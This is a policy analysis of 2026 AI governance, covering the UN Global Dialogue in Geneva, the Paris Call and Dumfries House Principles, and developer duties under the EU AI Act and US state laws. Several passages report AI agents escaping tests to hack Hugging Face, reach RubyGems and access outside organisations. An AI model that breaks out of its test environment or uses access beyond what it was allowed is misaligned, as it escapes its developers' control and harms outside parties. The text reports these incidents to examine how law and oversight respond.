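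One concern about international forums is that companies will shape their own duties. A large developer can send lawyers to every meeting, while a group representing data labellers may not be able to afford the flight. Governments have limited an industry's influence for this reason before, in the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which requires them to protect health policy from the tobacco industry's interests. AI differs from tobacco because officials cannot regulate frontier models well without information from the people who build them. This is a strong reason to hear from developers, but only a weak reason to let them decide the wording of their own duties.

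### Hiroshima, Seoul and New Delhi

In October 2023 the G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, which officials had negotiated through the Hiroshima process. Under the code, companies should act in line with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, and should not develop or deploy systems in ways that pose substantial risks to human rights. The OECD later set up a framework for companies to report on how they follow the code.

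At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework, to set its own limit on severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that limit.

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 focused more on how developing countries could benefit from AI. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that members of MAP-AI, the project behind October's open letter on human rights, made submissions to a new UN forum during and after the summit.

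### The UN Global Dialogue in Geneva

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in Resolution 79/325. Governments and "all relevant stakeholders" are meant to use it to discuss international cooperation and share lessons, according to *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, the UN's record of the closing session. The forum does not issue binding rules. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, describes it as the first universal forum with an Assembly mandate in which governments and others can discuss AI governance together.

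The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments largely controlled the agenda, because the Assembly's resolution listed the topics. Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia chaired the meeting after six months of consultations, according to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reports that the ambassadors invited states and outside organisations to apply to lead the discussions. Under the programme, each of the four themes was to have one co-chair from a government and one from outside government.

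Attendance figures differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives a total above 3,000, including 163 national delegations, more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations. EJIL: Talk! and *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), both give more than 4,200 participants. *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from the German political foundation FES, gives around 4,000. CADE's lower figures are probably safer to use because they come from its account of the official summary. The higher ones may include people who registered but did not attend.

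Based on CADE's figures, giving each of the 163 delegations three minutes to speak would take more than eight hours of a two-day meeting, and giving each of the 1,000 organisations the same time would take 50 hours. Even with parallel sessions, most of the organisations could attend but not speak.

### Human rights and oversight in one session

One session on the second day combined two of the resolution's topics: respect for human rights, and the transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight" of AI systems. In its submission, IHRB had warned against conflating transparency, accountability and oversight. Transparency means that people get information, accountability means that someone answers for harm, and human oversight is a practical check on a system while it operates. Even if a developer published everything it knew about a model, there might be nobody able to stop it.

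Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, opened the session with a comparison to new medicines, which can spend 10 to 15 years in trials and review before they go on sale. He then said that human oversight "cannot be just a rubber stamp", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*. He wants an identified person to have the authority, competence, time, independence and power to change a system or stop it. The clerk with 400 approvals a day lacks the time to meet this standard, and the safety lead who can only object lacks the power. Türk's definition is close to what Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, but it is one official's view, and governments have not adopted it.

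Sima Bahous, who heads UN Women, said the principles already exist but implementation and accountability are lacking. She wants responsibility to cover everyone from the designers of foundation models to the companies that build products on them, with mandatory safeguards before deployment. She cited a finding that 44% of the AI systems assessed showed gender bias.

Morocco's minister, Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, raised a difficulty for any such safeguard: nobody can easily measure, or even notice, how an algorithm changes a child's thinking. This is also a problem for due diligence, because a company can only act on harms that it or someone else can detect.

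The session's first panel consisted of Bahous, the minister, a judge from the Dominican Republic, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, a researcher on sustainable AI and the head of an Indian research centre. Nobody on the panel worked for a frontier developer, which kept companies from dominating the discussion but also meant that no company had to answer Bahous immediately.

### Which governments mentioned human rights

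EJIL: Talk! compared governments' written statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly called for human-centric AI grounded in international human rights law. Four other statements contained no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom:

- the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries
- the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building
- Türkiye
- Japan

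In their post, Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns conclude that governments are divided over whether the world needs a rights-based approach to AI. That is probably true, but these statements are fairly weak evidence for it. Uruguay itself belongs to the Group of 77, so the group's silence does not mean all its members object. A joint statement usually contains only what every member will accept. Japan led the Hiroshima process, whose code refers companies to the Guiding Principles.

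The statements are better evidence of priorities. Access to AI technology and the ability to govern it came up repeatedly, and Ayalew and colleagues see this as the area where the UN could obtain commitments. A government whose citizens can barely use frontier models may reasonably care more about getting access than about how a developer in California conducts due diligence. But the two concerns are connected, because frontier AI already affects data labellers in Kenya and people scored by imported software, whether or not their governments can afford to build it.

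### What reached the Co-Chairs' Summary

The participants did not negotiate or sign a final text. Instead, the two co-chairs issued a summary, and UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital technology office, lists the four areas in which they saw agreement emerging:

- AI has great promise for development, provided that people weigh its risks and countries build the capacity to use it.
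- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- Respect for human rights, and especially the protection of children, "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle".
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring them together.

The wording on human rights is useful because it covers a developer's design and training of a model. However, it does not specify who must consider human rights, and a company could consider a harm and still release the model. None of the four areas mentions human oversight, although half of a session was about it and Tammsaar had hoped beforehand for "meaningful human oversight".

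Five civil society coalitions had asked for much more in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which they published on 31 July. They wanted the co-chairs to state that international human rights law already applies to how companies design, sell and use AI. They also wanted states and companies to carry out human rights due diligence and impact assessments before harm occurs. For people harmed by an AI decision, they asked for an accountable person in the decision process and clear time limits for obtaining a remedy.

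They also proposed "red lines", uses of AI that governments should ban or suspend. Their examples include biometric mass surveillance, social scoring that leads to worse treatment, manipulative design, systems that select targets without meaningful human control, and AI that meaningfully helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

None of these specific requests appears among the four areas of agreement, which isn't surprising for a summary meant to reflect 163 countries. Their absence still shows the limits of inclusion, since the coalitions could speak and publish their own account, but the two ambassadors decided what counted as agreement. The coalitions thanked the ambassadors for their "careful stewardship" but complained that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented and that governments rarely engaged directly with other participants.

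The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027. The coalitions want help with visas for participants from poorer countries. Linda Bonyo, a Kenyan lawyer who co-chaired the human rights session, said participants from Africa and elsewhere had already had trouble getting visas for Geneva. Visas for New York could be even harder for some of them to get. The coalitions also want at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels, and they would like the next co-chairs to consult on the agenda at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting that falls between the two Dialogues.

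Some practical work began without waiting for governments. At the Geneva meeting on 8 July, the UN human rights office's B-Tech project and the consultancy BSR launched joint work on building due diligence into the design of AI products. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports that 180 people attended the meeting.

### Three shorter texts

Between September and December, smaller groups produced three texts aimed more directly at frontier developers.

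| | Call for Control (September) | Paris Call (November) | Dumfries House Principles (December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafters | Governments; Norway and Finland head the list of signatories | Participants in talks that France hosted | The Ditchley Foundation, in confidential talks with companies, officials, academics and civil society |
| Supporters | 22 political leaders, no companies | Six or nine governments and nine or ten companies, depending on the list | Companies and others who contributed; reports conflict on whether anyone signed |
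| Words on rights | "In line with international law"; no mention of human rights | No mention of human rights | No heading mentions human rights; one mentions human dignity |
| Words on oversight | AI must stay under "human direction, oversight and control" | Shutdown mechanisms and oversight by national authorities; no mention of "human oversight" | "Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate" |
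| Duties on developers | Mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation with sufficient access | Disclose known risks, support outside evaluation "where appropriate", be able to shut models down | Make AI safe, honest and transparent by design |
| Follow-up | Explore a new international institution | A shared framework and a public store of test results, with no deadline | No body to check compliance |

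### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) by 21 September, when it was published. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, but nobody from the United States or China.

The signatories demand human oversight but do not mention human rights. They may have thought that "international law" covered the subject, and for states it does, since it includes human rights law. It covers much less for companies, because human rights law mainly binds states. A developer could therefore accept this sentence and still deny any particular responsibility to a woman whose job application its model marked down.

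The omission probably doesn't reflect opposition to human rights. The European Commission's president and Australia's prime minister both signed the text, and the EU and Australia had invoked human rights law in Geneva two months earlier. Türkiye's foreign minister also signed, although Türkiye had not mentioned rights in its Geneva statement. The drafters may have chosen broader wording to attract more signatures, or they may have been thinking mainly of the summer's security incidents, which the text describes. The text contains little about a company's responsibilities to particular people.

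The leaders make a firmer request of companies, asking them to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Asking companies to make testing mandatory is odd, however, because governments are the ones that can require it by law.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November, governments and companies signed a longer declaration at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The Élysée published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

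The lists of signatories also differ. The Dutch list has nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but adds a tenth company, Japan's Sakana AI. An official list is the better source for which governments signed. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list.

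The text does not use the terms "human rights" or "human oversight". Its signatories cite the Hiroshima process as groundwork but do not repeat its reference to the Guiding Principles. The closest they come to individual rights is a clause in which policymakers recognise a need to clarify who is responsible for "large-scale damages", which would not cover harm to a single person, such as someone wrongly rejected for a job.

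The missing phrase matters less for oversight, because the signatories promise some of what it stands for. Companies and governments commit to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models, including during training and internal use. This would cover agents that no customer is using, like the ones that broke into Hugging Face. Policymakers also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, which could help a safety lead whose objections the chief executive has ignored.

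The shutdown promise covers only operations within the developer's control. A developer cannot shut down a copy that someone has downloaded, or a model like the one Anthropic delivered to the Pentagon. The promise also does not specify who decides on a shutdown or how fast it must take effect. OpenAI has described a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds, so the promise may have required little change from the company.

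Other parts are worded more weakly. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same sentence later adds "as appropriate". They only "acknowledge" the risk of people removing a model's safeguards. On incident reporting, the signatories recognise the value of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, but they do not create one.

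CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objects that the declaration lacks force. The text supports that criticism, since it contains no deadlines, common limits on risk or penalties. September's White House accord is also non-binding, but it sets dates. Under the accord, developers should have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December, and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company meets these deadlines, though nobody knows what will happen if it doesn't.

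### The Dumfries House Principles

In September, King Charles III invited AI company leaders, officials and civil society representatives to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions on international affairs, then held confidential talks on a text and published ten principles on 4 December.

The New Statesman (Ghana)'s *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026) lists all the principles' headings. Half of them set some kind of limit. For example, AI must serve people and the environment, power "should not be unaccountable", and "prudence at the frontier is common sense". Others are closer to advertising, such as the first, which calls AI "an essential engine of human progress".

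ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that developers must address unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks". Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), relying on Politico, describes guidance under each heading, including that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions about them, in areas such as health, education, justice and security. Many job seekers in Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt's experiment valued this kind of appeal. Thesis9 doesn't name hiring among these areas, so the supermarket's applicant would have to argue that it is consequential enough.

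The heading on oversight refers to human accountability, while ABC News reports that the principles require humans to always be in control. Accountability is a weaker requirement than control, because a chief executive can be accountable for a system that nobody can stop.

Reports conflict on whether the companies signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories, but Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, writes that the principles have no list of signatories. The best source is the publisher, The Ditchley Foundation. Its *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names companies whose people took part in the work, but no signatories. It quotes George Osborne of OpenAI as saying the company "welcomes" the principles.

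A company that signed the principles made a commitment that others can later hold it to. If its staff only joined the discussions, the principles are closer to an expectation that the company helped to write. Osborne's statement that developers must ensure "people are always in control" is easier to quote back at OpenAI than any of the ten headings.

The foundation says it did not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praised the initiative for looking "beyond regulation", according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). The computer scientist Stuart Russell also welcomed the principles, but said companies cannot go on as if they alone decide what happens. Thesis9 sees the principles as useful because journalists, regulators and campaigners can point to them. Specific promises, such as the human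 appeal, are more useful for this than "prudence", which every company will say it already practises.

### What changes when companies help to write the text

Across the three texts, the demands on developers get weaker as companies become more involved. Only governments signed the Call, and they asked for mandatory testing. Companies signed the Paris text, in which signatories agreed to support outside evaluation "where appropriate". Companies helped develop the Dumfries House text in private, and its headings contain no specific duty to test.

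This pattern fits the worry that companies shape their own duties, but three texts are not much evidence. The texts also had different purposes, since the Dumfries talks were about values. Governments themselves may have wanted soft language to protect their own AI industries. The Paris Call is more specific than the Call for Control on shutting down models and protecting whistleblowers. The Geneva summary, which two ambassadors wrote, places lighter demands on developers than the Paris Call does, and seeking broad agreement among countries can weaken a text as much as lobbying can.

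Company signatures also have an advantage. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft made promises in Paris that a declaration by governments alone could not have obtained from them. The US government did not sign, although its Treasury secretary had joined the discussions. This limits the advantage, because the Paris promises depend heavily on national authorities and the American authorities have accepted no role under them.

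Drafting in public would reduce the worry with few drawbacks. If the Ditchley Foundation had published successive drafts with the changes each group requested, outsiders could see whether a company had removed a duty. The King has said that the talks included "robust debate" and some disagreement, but the public does not know what the disagreement was about. Companies might speak less frankly in public, which is a good reason to keep some conversations private but not to withhold the drafts.

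### One new institution or many linked ones

The leaders who signed the Call want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds. On 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). In contrast, the MAP-AI letter favours connected initiatives built on existing institutions.

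A single institution would be most useful for verification and emergencies. If a developer finds that its model can copy itself onto other companies' computers, someone has to decide which governments to warn and convene them. With several overlapping forums, each might assume that another was responding. Small countries also cannot send experts to all the forums, and many have no seat at the G7 or the OECD.

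However, new institutions take time to set up. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in December 1953, but its statute didn't take effect until July 1957. AI capabilities could change greatly in three and a half years. Lobbyists could also concentrate on a single regulator, and one or two powerful governments could block it. An institution built around capability thresholds might do little about discrimination or surveillance. The five coalitions therefore want more money for the UN human rights office, whose staff already work on those subjects.

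Civil aviation offers a model for combining the two approaches. A UN agency sets minimum safety standards and audits how well countries supervise compliance, while national regulators certify aircraft. A small international body could do something similar for frontier models and leave discrimination, surveillance and remedy to institutions that already deal with them. This would probably address much of the MAP-AI letter's concern about a single global regulator. But aircraft inspectors work from shared technical standards, which frontier AI does not yet have.

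Neither approach can achieve much without the United States and China. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* reports that China aims to build an alternative institutional structure for AI governance. An inspection body that neither country had joined would need invitations from the developers, and they could withdraw those invitations after a bad result.

Britain hopes to bring both countries into one agreement. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes them, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants leaders to approve a global AI deal at its Manchester summit, according to ABC News. The summit is in November 2027, when Guterres's year runs out, and Burnham has warned that waiting until then would be too slow. Most of the 163 countries that sent delegations to Geneva are not G20 members.

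## Which expectations have become law

Nobody can break a rule like "AI must remain under human oversight", because it does not specify who must do what. The declarations of 2026 contain many such sentences. To turn one into an obligation, a legislature has to decide who owes the duty, what triggers it, what they must do and when, what records they must keep, and the penalty for not complying.

### Rewriting one sentence as a duty

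Suppose a legislature decides that human oversight should at least mean that a developer can halt its own models. It might write the duty like this:

| Part | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Duty-holder | A company that trains a general-purpose model |
| Trigger | and has used more than 10²⁶ operations to do so |
| Required act | must be able to stop the model's output on every computer it controls within five minutes of an order from a named duty officer. |
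| Record | It must test this every three months in front of an outside observer, keep the logs for five years, |
| Deadline | and send the results to the regulator within 14 days of each test. |
| Sanction | If it cannot stop the model, or has not tested the stop, the regulator may fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. |

Companies can evade a duty if any part of it is missing. Without a trigger, a developer can say that its model was only an experiment and the duty had not begun. Without a record, the regulator must rely on the developer's claim that the shutdown works. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September, and a quarterly test might have revealed the fault earlier. The developers who signed the Paris Call promised to have shutdown mechanisms. Their promise has a duty-holder and an act, but no deadline or penalty.

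The rewritten duty is also much narrower than the original sentence. Duties that companies can follow and regulators can check usually cover less than the principle behind them. This one does not help a job applicant whose rejection a clerk approves in 72 seconds, and it cannot cover copies of a model that other people have downloaded. A developer could also pass every test and still fail to order a stop when it should. The legislature could instead require "effective human oversight" of everything a developer does, but then a court would have to decide what "effective" means, perhaps years later.

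### What the AI Act requires of model developers

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in Dublin on 14 October that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). She was describing the Commission's enforcement of the AI Act, which gives model developers a list of more specific duties rather than that general one.

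Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model for regulators and for the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. These providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

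The definition of systemic risk determines whether these duties have much to do with human rights. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and must significantly affect the EU market, either through a model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain.

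The bias against the mother who applied to the supermarket could meet parts of this definition. If hundreds of vendors build hiring software on the same model, one fault spreads to thousands of employers and affects the right to equal treatment. But the developer can reply that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities, since a much smaller model could mark her down for the same career gap. That argument is fairly strong under the wording of the Act, although it does not reduce the harm.

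The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the details of the AI Act. Companies can sign it voluntarily and use it to show that they comply. Signatories must always analyse four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. When they look for other systemic risks, they also consider risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination and threats to privacy or free expression. The company makes the first decision on whether any of these is systemic for its model, and it can end its inquiry early into any that it concludes is not.

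The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model developers, can disagree with that conclusion. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights alongside the Code's four risks, without ranking them lower. The notice cannot change the Code, but a developer that had never examined discrimination would be unwise to rely on the Code's shorter list.

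Article 55 has most of the parts of an enforceable obligation: a duty-holder, a computing threshold that triggers the duty, documentation requirements and, since August, a sanction. Its weak point is that the required act, "assess and mitigate", does not specify how much risk may remain. The Commission would therefore find it easier to punish a developer for skipping an assessment than for making a poor decision based on one.

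### Why a developer may escape Articles 14 and 27

The Act's rules on human oversight and on assessing effects on rights apply to high-risk AI systems, and a model on its own does not count as a system. A vendor that turns a general-purpose model into hiring software becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The vendor must design the software for human oversight under Article 14, and the deployer must assign competent people to oversee it. The model's developer is mainly required to give the vendor information.

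Article 27, which requires an assessment of effects on fundamental rights, covers even fewer organisations. As Ferrigno and colleagues explain, it applies to public bodies, private operators that provide public services, and deployers of systems that score people's credit or price life and health insurance. A public employment office that screens CVs therefore has to carry out the assessment, while a supermarket that uses the same software does not.

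A developer that screens its own job applicants with its own model would be both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system, so Article 14 would apply. Article 27 would not apply, because the developer is a private employer. A developer that sells only access to a model can avoid both articles.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but a July amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Stand-alone systems such as hiring software now have until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the deadlines for high-risk AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices move to 2028.

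Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes it to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. That is a reasonable ground for a delay, but for 16 months the Commission can fine a developer over systemic risk while nobody can enforce Article 14 for the software that rejects the mother.

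### A ban on sexual images made without consent

The same amendment added a human rights duty that does apply to some developers. It prohibits companies from selling or supplying AI systems intended to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems not intended for these uses if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A company that offers its own image generator therefore has a definite duty to protect people who may never use it.

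The ban applies less clearly to the developer in the earlier case, where strangers retrain an open-weight model to make such images for blackmail, though the blackmailers would be breaking the law. The ban covers systems, and the developer may have published only a model. The legislators also describe adequate safeguards as ones that withstand foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification", and retraining is probably a significant modification.

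This ban shows that legislators can write an enforceable human rights duty for AI companies when the harm is specific. They defined the forbidden result, the people the ban protects and the safeguards that may count as adequate, including filtering training data and blocking known misuse. Discrimination across every possible use of a model is much harder to define this way.

### What the Commission can do

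Model developers' duties under the Act became binding in August 2025, but Tech Policy Press points out that the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until August 2026.

The European Commission can now demand information, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, up to the level of access the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, so that the company cannot use the logs to prepare for the next test.

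In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if it has initial grounds for believing the company has broken the Act. A fine takes longer because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings, give it at least 21 days to reply in writing, and let it see the evidence.

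These powers work better for a model on sale than for one a company uses only internally. The Commission can have a product withdrawn, but a model that escaped during a test may never have been a product. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, who warns that a provider can say it has shut down one model and is using another. Pandit suggests that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require, such as cutting a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem.

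The AI Office may also lack staff. Before the new powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. By September the Office had sent requests for information to more than 30 providers, so it had little more than one safety specialist for each.

### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first major cases will probably concern agents that broke out of tests. In October the AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI, whose models had hacked Hugging Face, and to Anthropic, whose model had gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews article cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the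 companies monitor the use of their models.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

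A violation may be easier to prove in a separate incident. In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report the Act required. The duty to report already applied in May, but the Commission's power to fine began only on 2 August, after both this incident and the July hack of Hugging Face. OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for earlier conduct, but this would not protect it if its risk assessments were still inadequate after that date.

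### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

The larger dispute is about the Act's exemption for research, testing or development of a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes from a test as one the company has put into service.

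The wording largely supports him. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An escaped agent does not fit that definition well, because nobody intended it to leave the laboratory. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product enters the market.

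The Commission's best argument comes from Article 55, which requires providers to address systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The Commission told Soares that these duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. This argument is persuasive if the company already sells the model or later releases it, because the company is then plainly a provider and its assessment should cover what happened in the laboratory. The argument is much less persuasive for an experimental model that the company never releases. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that the Act may not require companies to report future ones.

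A Commission official took a narrower position and told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews reports that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. But laboratories must follow biosafety rules before anything escapes. On this account, the Commission could step in only after the developer had lost control, which is too late for a law meant to keep AI under human oversight.

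The exemption may also fail to protect people it was meant for. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish models and code with their papers, on sites such as GitHub, may be liable under the Act. A doctoral student who shares a small model could face more legal risk than a company that runs a far more dangerous one internally. An amendment could fix both problems by basing the exemption on how dangerous the research is rather than on whether its results have been published.

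### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe has already drafted a similar exemption. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty that protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and countries outside Europe can also join it. It exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test that exposed private data on Hugging Face would be hard to exempt under that wording.

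The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the first to sign. But it binds only states that ratify it, and it takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. That had not happened by the end of 2025.

States that join must apply the convention to their public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. For other private companies, each state can either apply the convention's principles and obligations directly or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". It must declare which it has chosen, and it may change its declaration later.

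That choice makes a large difference for frontier developers. One government could require every developer to assess its effects on human rights, as HUDERIA recommends. Another could point to existing consumer law and a voluntary code, and argue that these are appropriate. The second government would still have to address the risks from companies, but other states would find it difficult to show that its measures were inadequate.

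The flexibility was probably a concession to get the United States to sign. It also means the convention imposes no duties on developers until a state writes them into its own law. The convention excludes national defence, so it would not have governed the use of Maven in Iran.

### The EU's corporate due diligence directive

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive also makes human rights due diligence compulsory for very large companies in any industry. Freshfields' *OECD Publishes Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) lists it among the laws that impose binding duties covering some AI risks. The directive requires companies to identify, prevent and end harm to human rights and the environment, which makes it the EU law closest to the UN Guiding Principles.

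In February 2026 the EU narrowed the directive. It now covers a European company only if the company has more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million. It covers a company from outside the EU if its turnover inside the EU is more than €1.5 billion, whatever its number of employees. The duties apply from July 2029.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Microsoft easily exceed the directive's threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic probably will too, since a company with $20 billion in worldwide revenue would need to earn only about 9% of it in the EU. France's Mistral, the best-known European developer, almost certainly has too few employees to be covered.

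Under the directive, a developer that meets the threshold would have to examine its own operations, its subsidiaries and its suppliers, but only a small part of what happens after a sale, mainly distribution, transport and storage. This would include the working conditions of its data labellers and arguably harms from a chatbot that it runs itself, but probably not how a vendor or a supermarket uses its model. The Guiding Principles do include such customers, and many of the worst harms from a general-purpose model happen when customers use it. Legislators designed the directive with the makers of clothes and cars in mind, whose human rights problems are mostly in their supply chains.

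### Three American state laws

The state laws in California, New York and Illinois are aimed much more directly at frontier developers. They use the same definitions, so the main differences are in what they require:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Shared duties of large developers | Publish a framework for catastrophic risk and report serious incidents | The same | The same |
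| Notable additions | Give the state summaries of risks from internal use; protect whistleblowers | Register with the state | Undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| Duty to respect human rights | None | None | None |
| Mention of human oversight | In the definition of catastrophic risk | In the same definition | In the same definition |

These laws do well on most parts of the test. They identify the companies, set a trigger in computing operations and revenue, and require published records. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are small for the companies involved, since most of the duties apply only above $500 million in revenue. At that threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, while the EU could fine the same company €15 million.

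California's law is again weakest in what it requires developers to do. A large developer must follow its own framework and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the law does not forbid it to release a dangerous model. A company with a cautious framework can therefore break the law in more ways than a company with a vague one.

The three laws mention human oversight only indirectly. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight". It also includes a model that escapes the control of its developer or user. The definition makes loss of oversight a risk that the developer must manage, but it does not require a named person with the authority to stop the model. The harm must also be catastrophic in scale. The hack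 of Hugging Face was the kind of conduct the definition covers, but a hack that cost $10 million to clean up would be far below the $1 billion threshold.

California's law is clearer than the EU's on internal testing. It requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model evades its oversight mechanisms. This duty applies to an American company even if the model was never on sale.

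### Who carries which duty

The laws fit a general pattern in which safety duties fall on developers, while duties about rights fall mostly on deployers and states:

| Law | Who owes the duty | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable models | Public safety, and rights where the risk is systemic |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 27 | Providers and some deployers of high-risk systems | Health, safety and fundamental rights |
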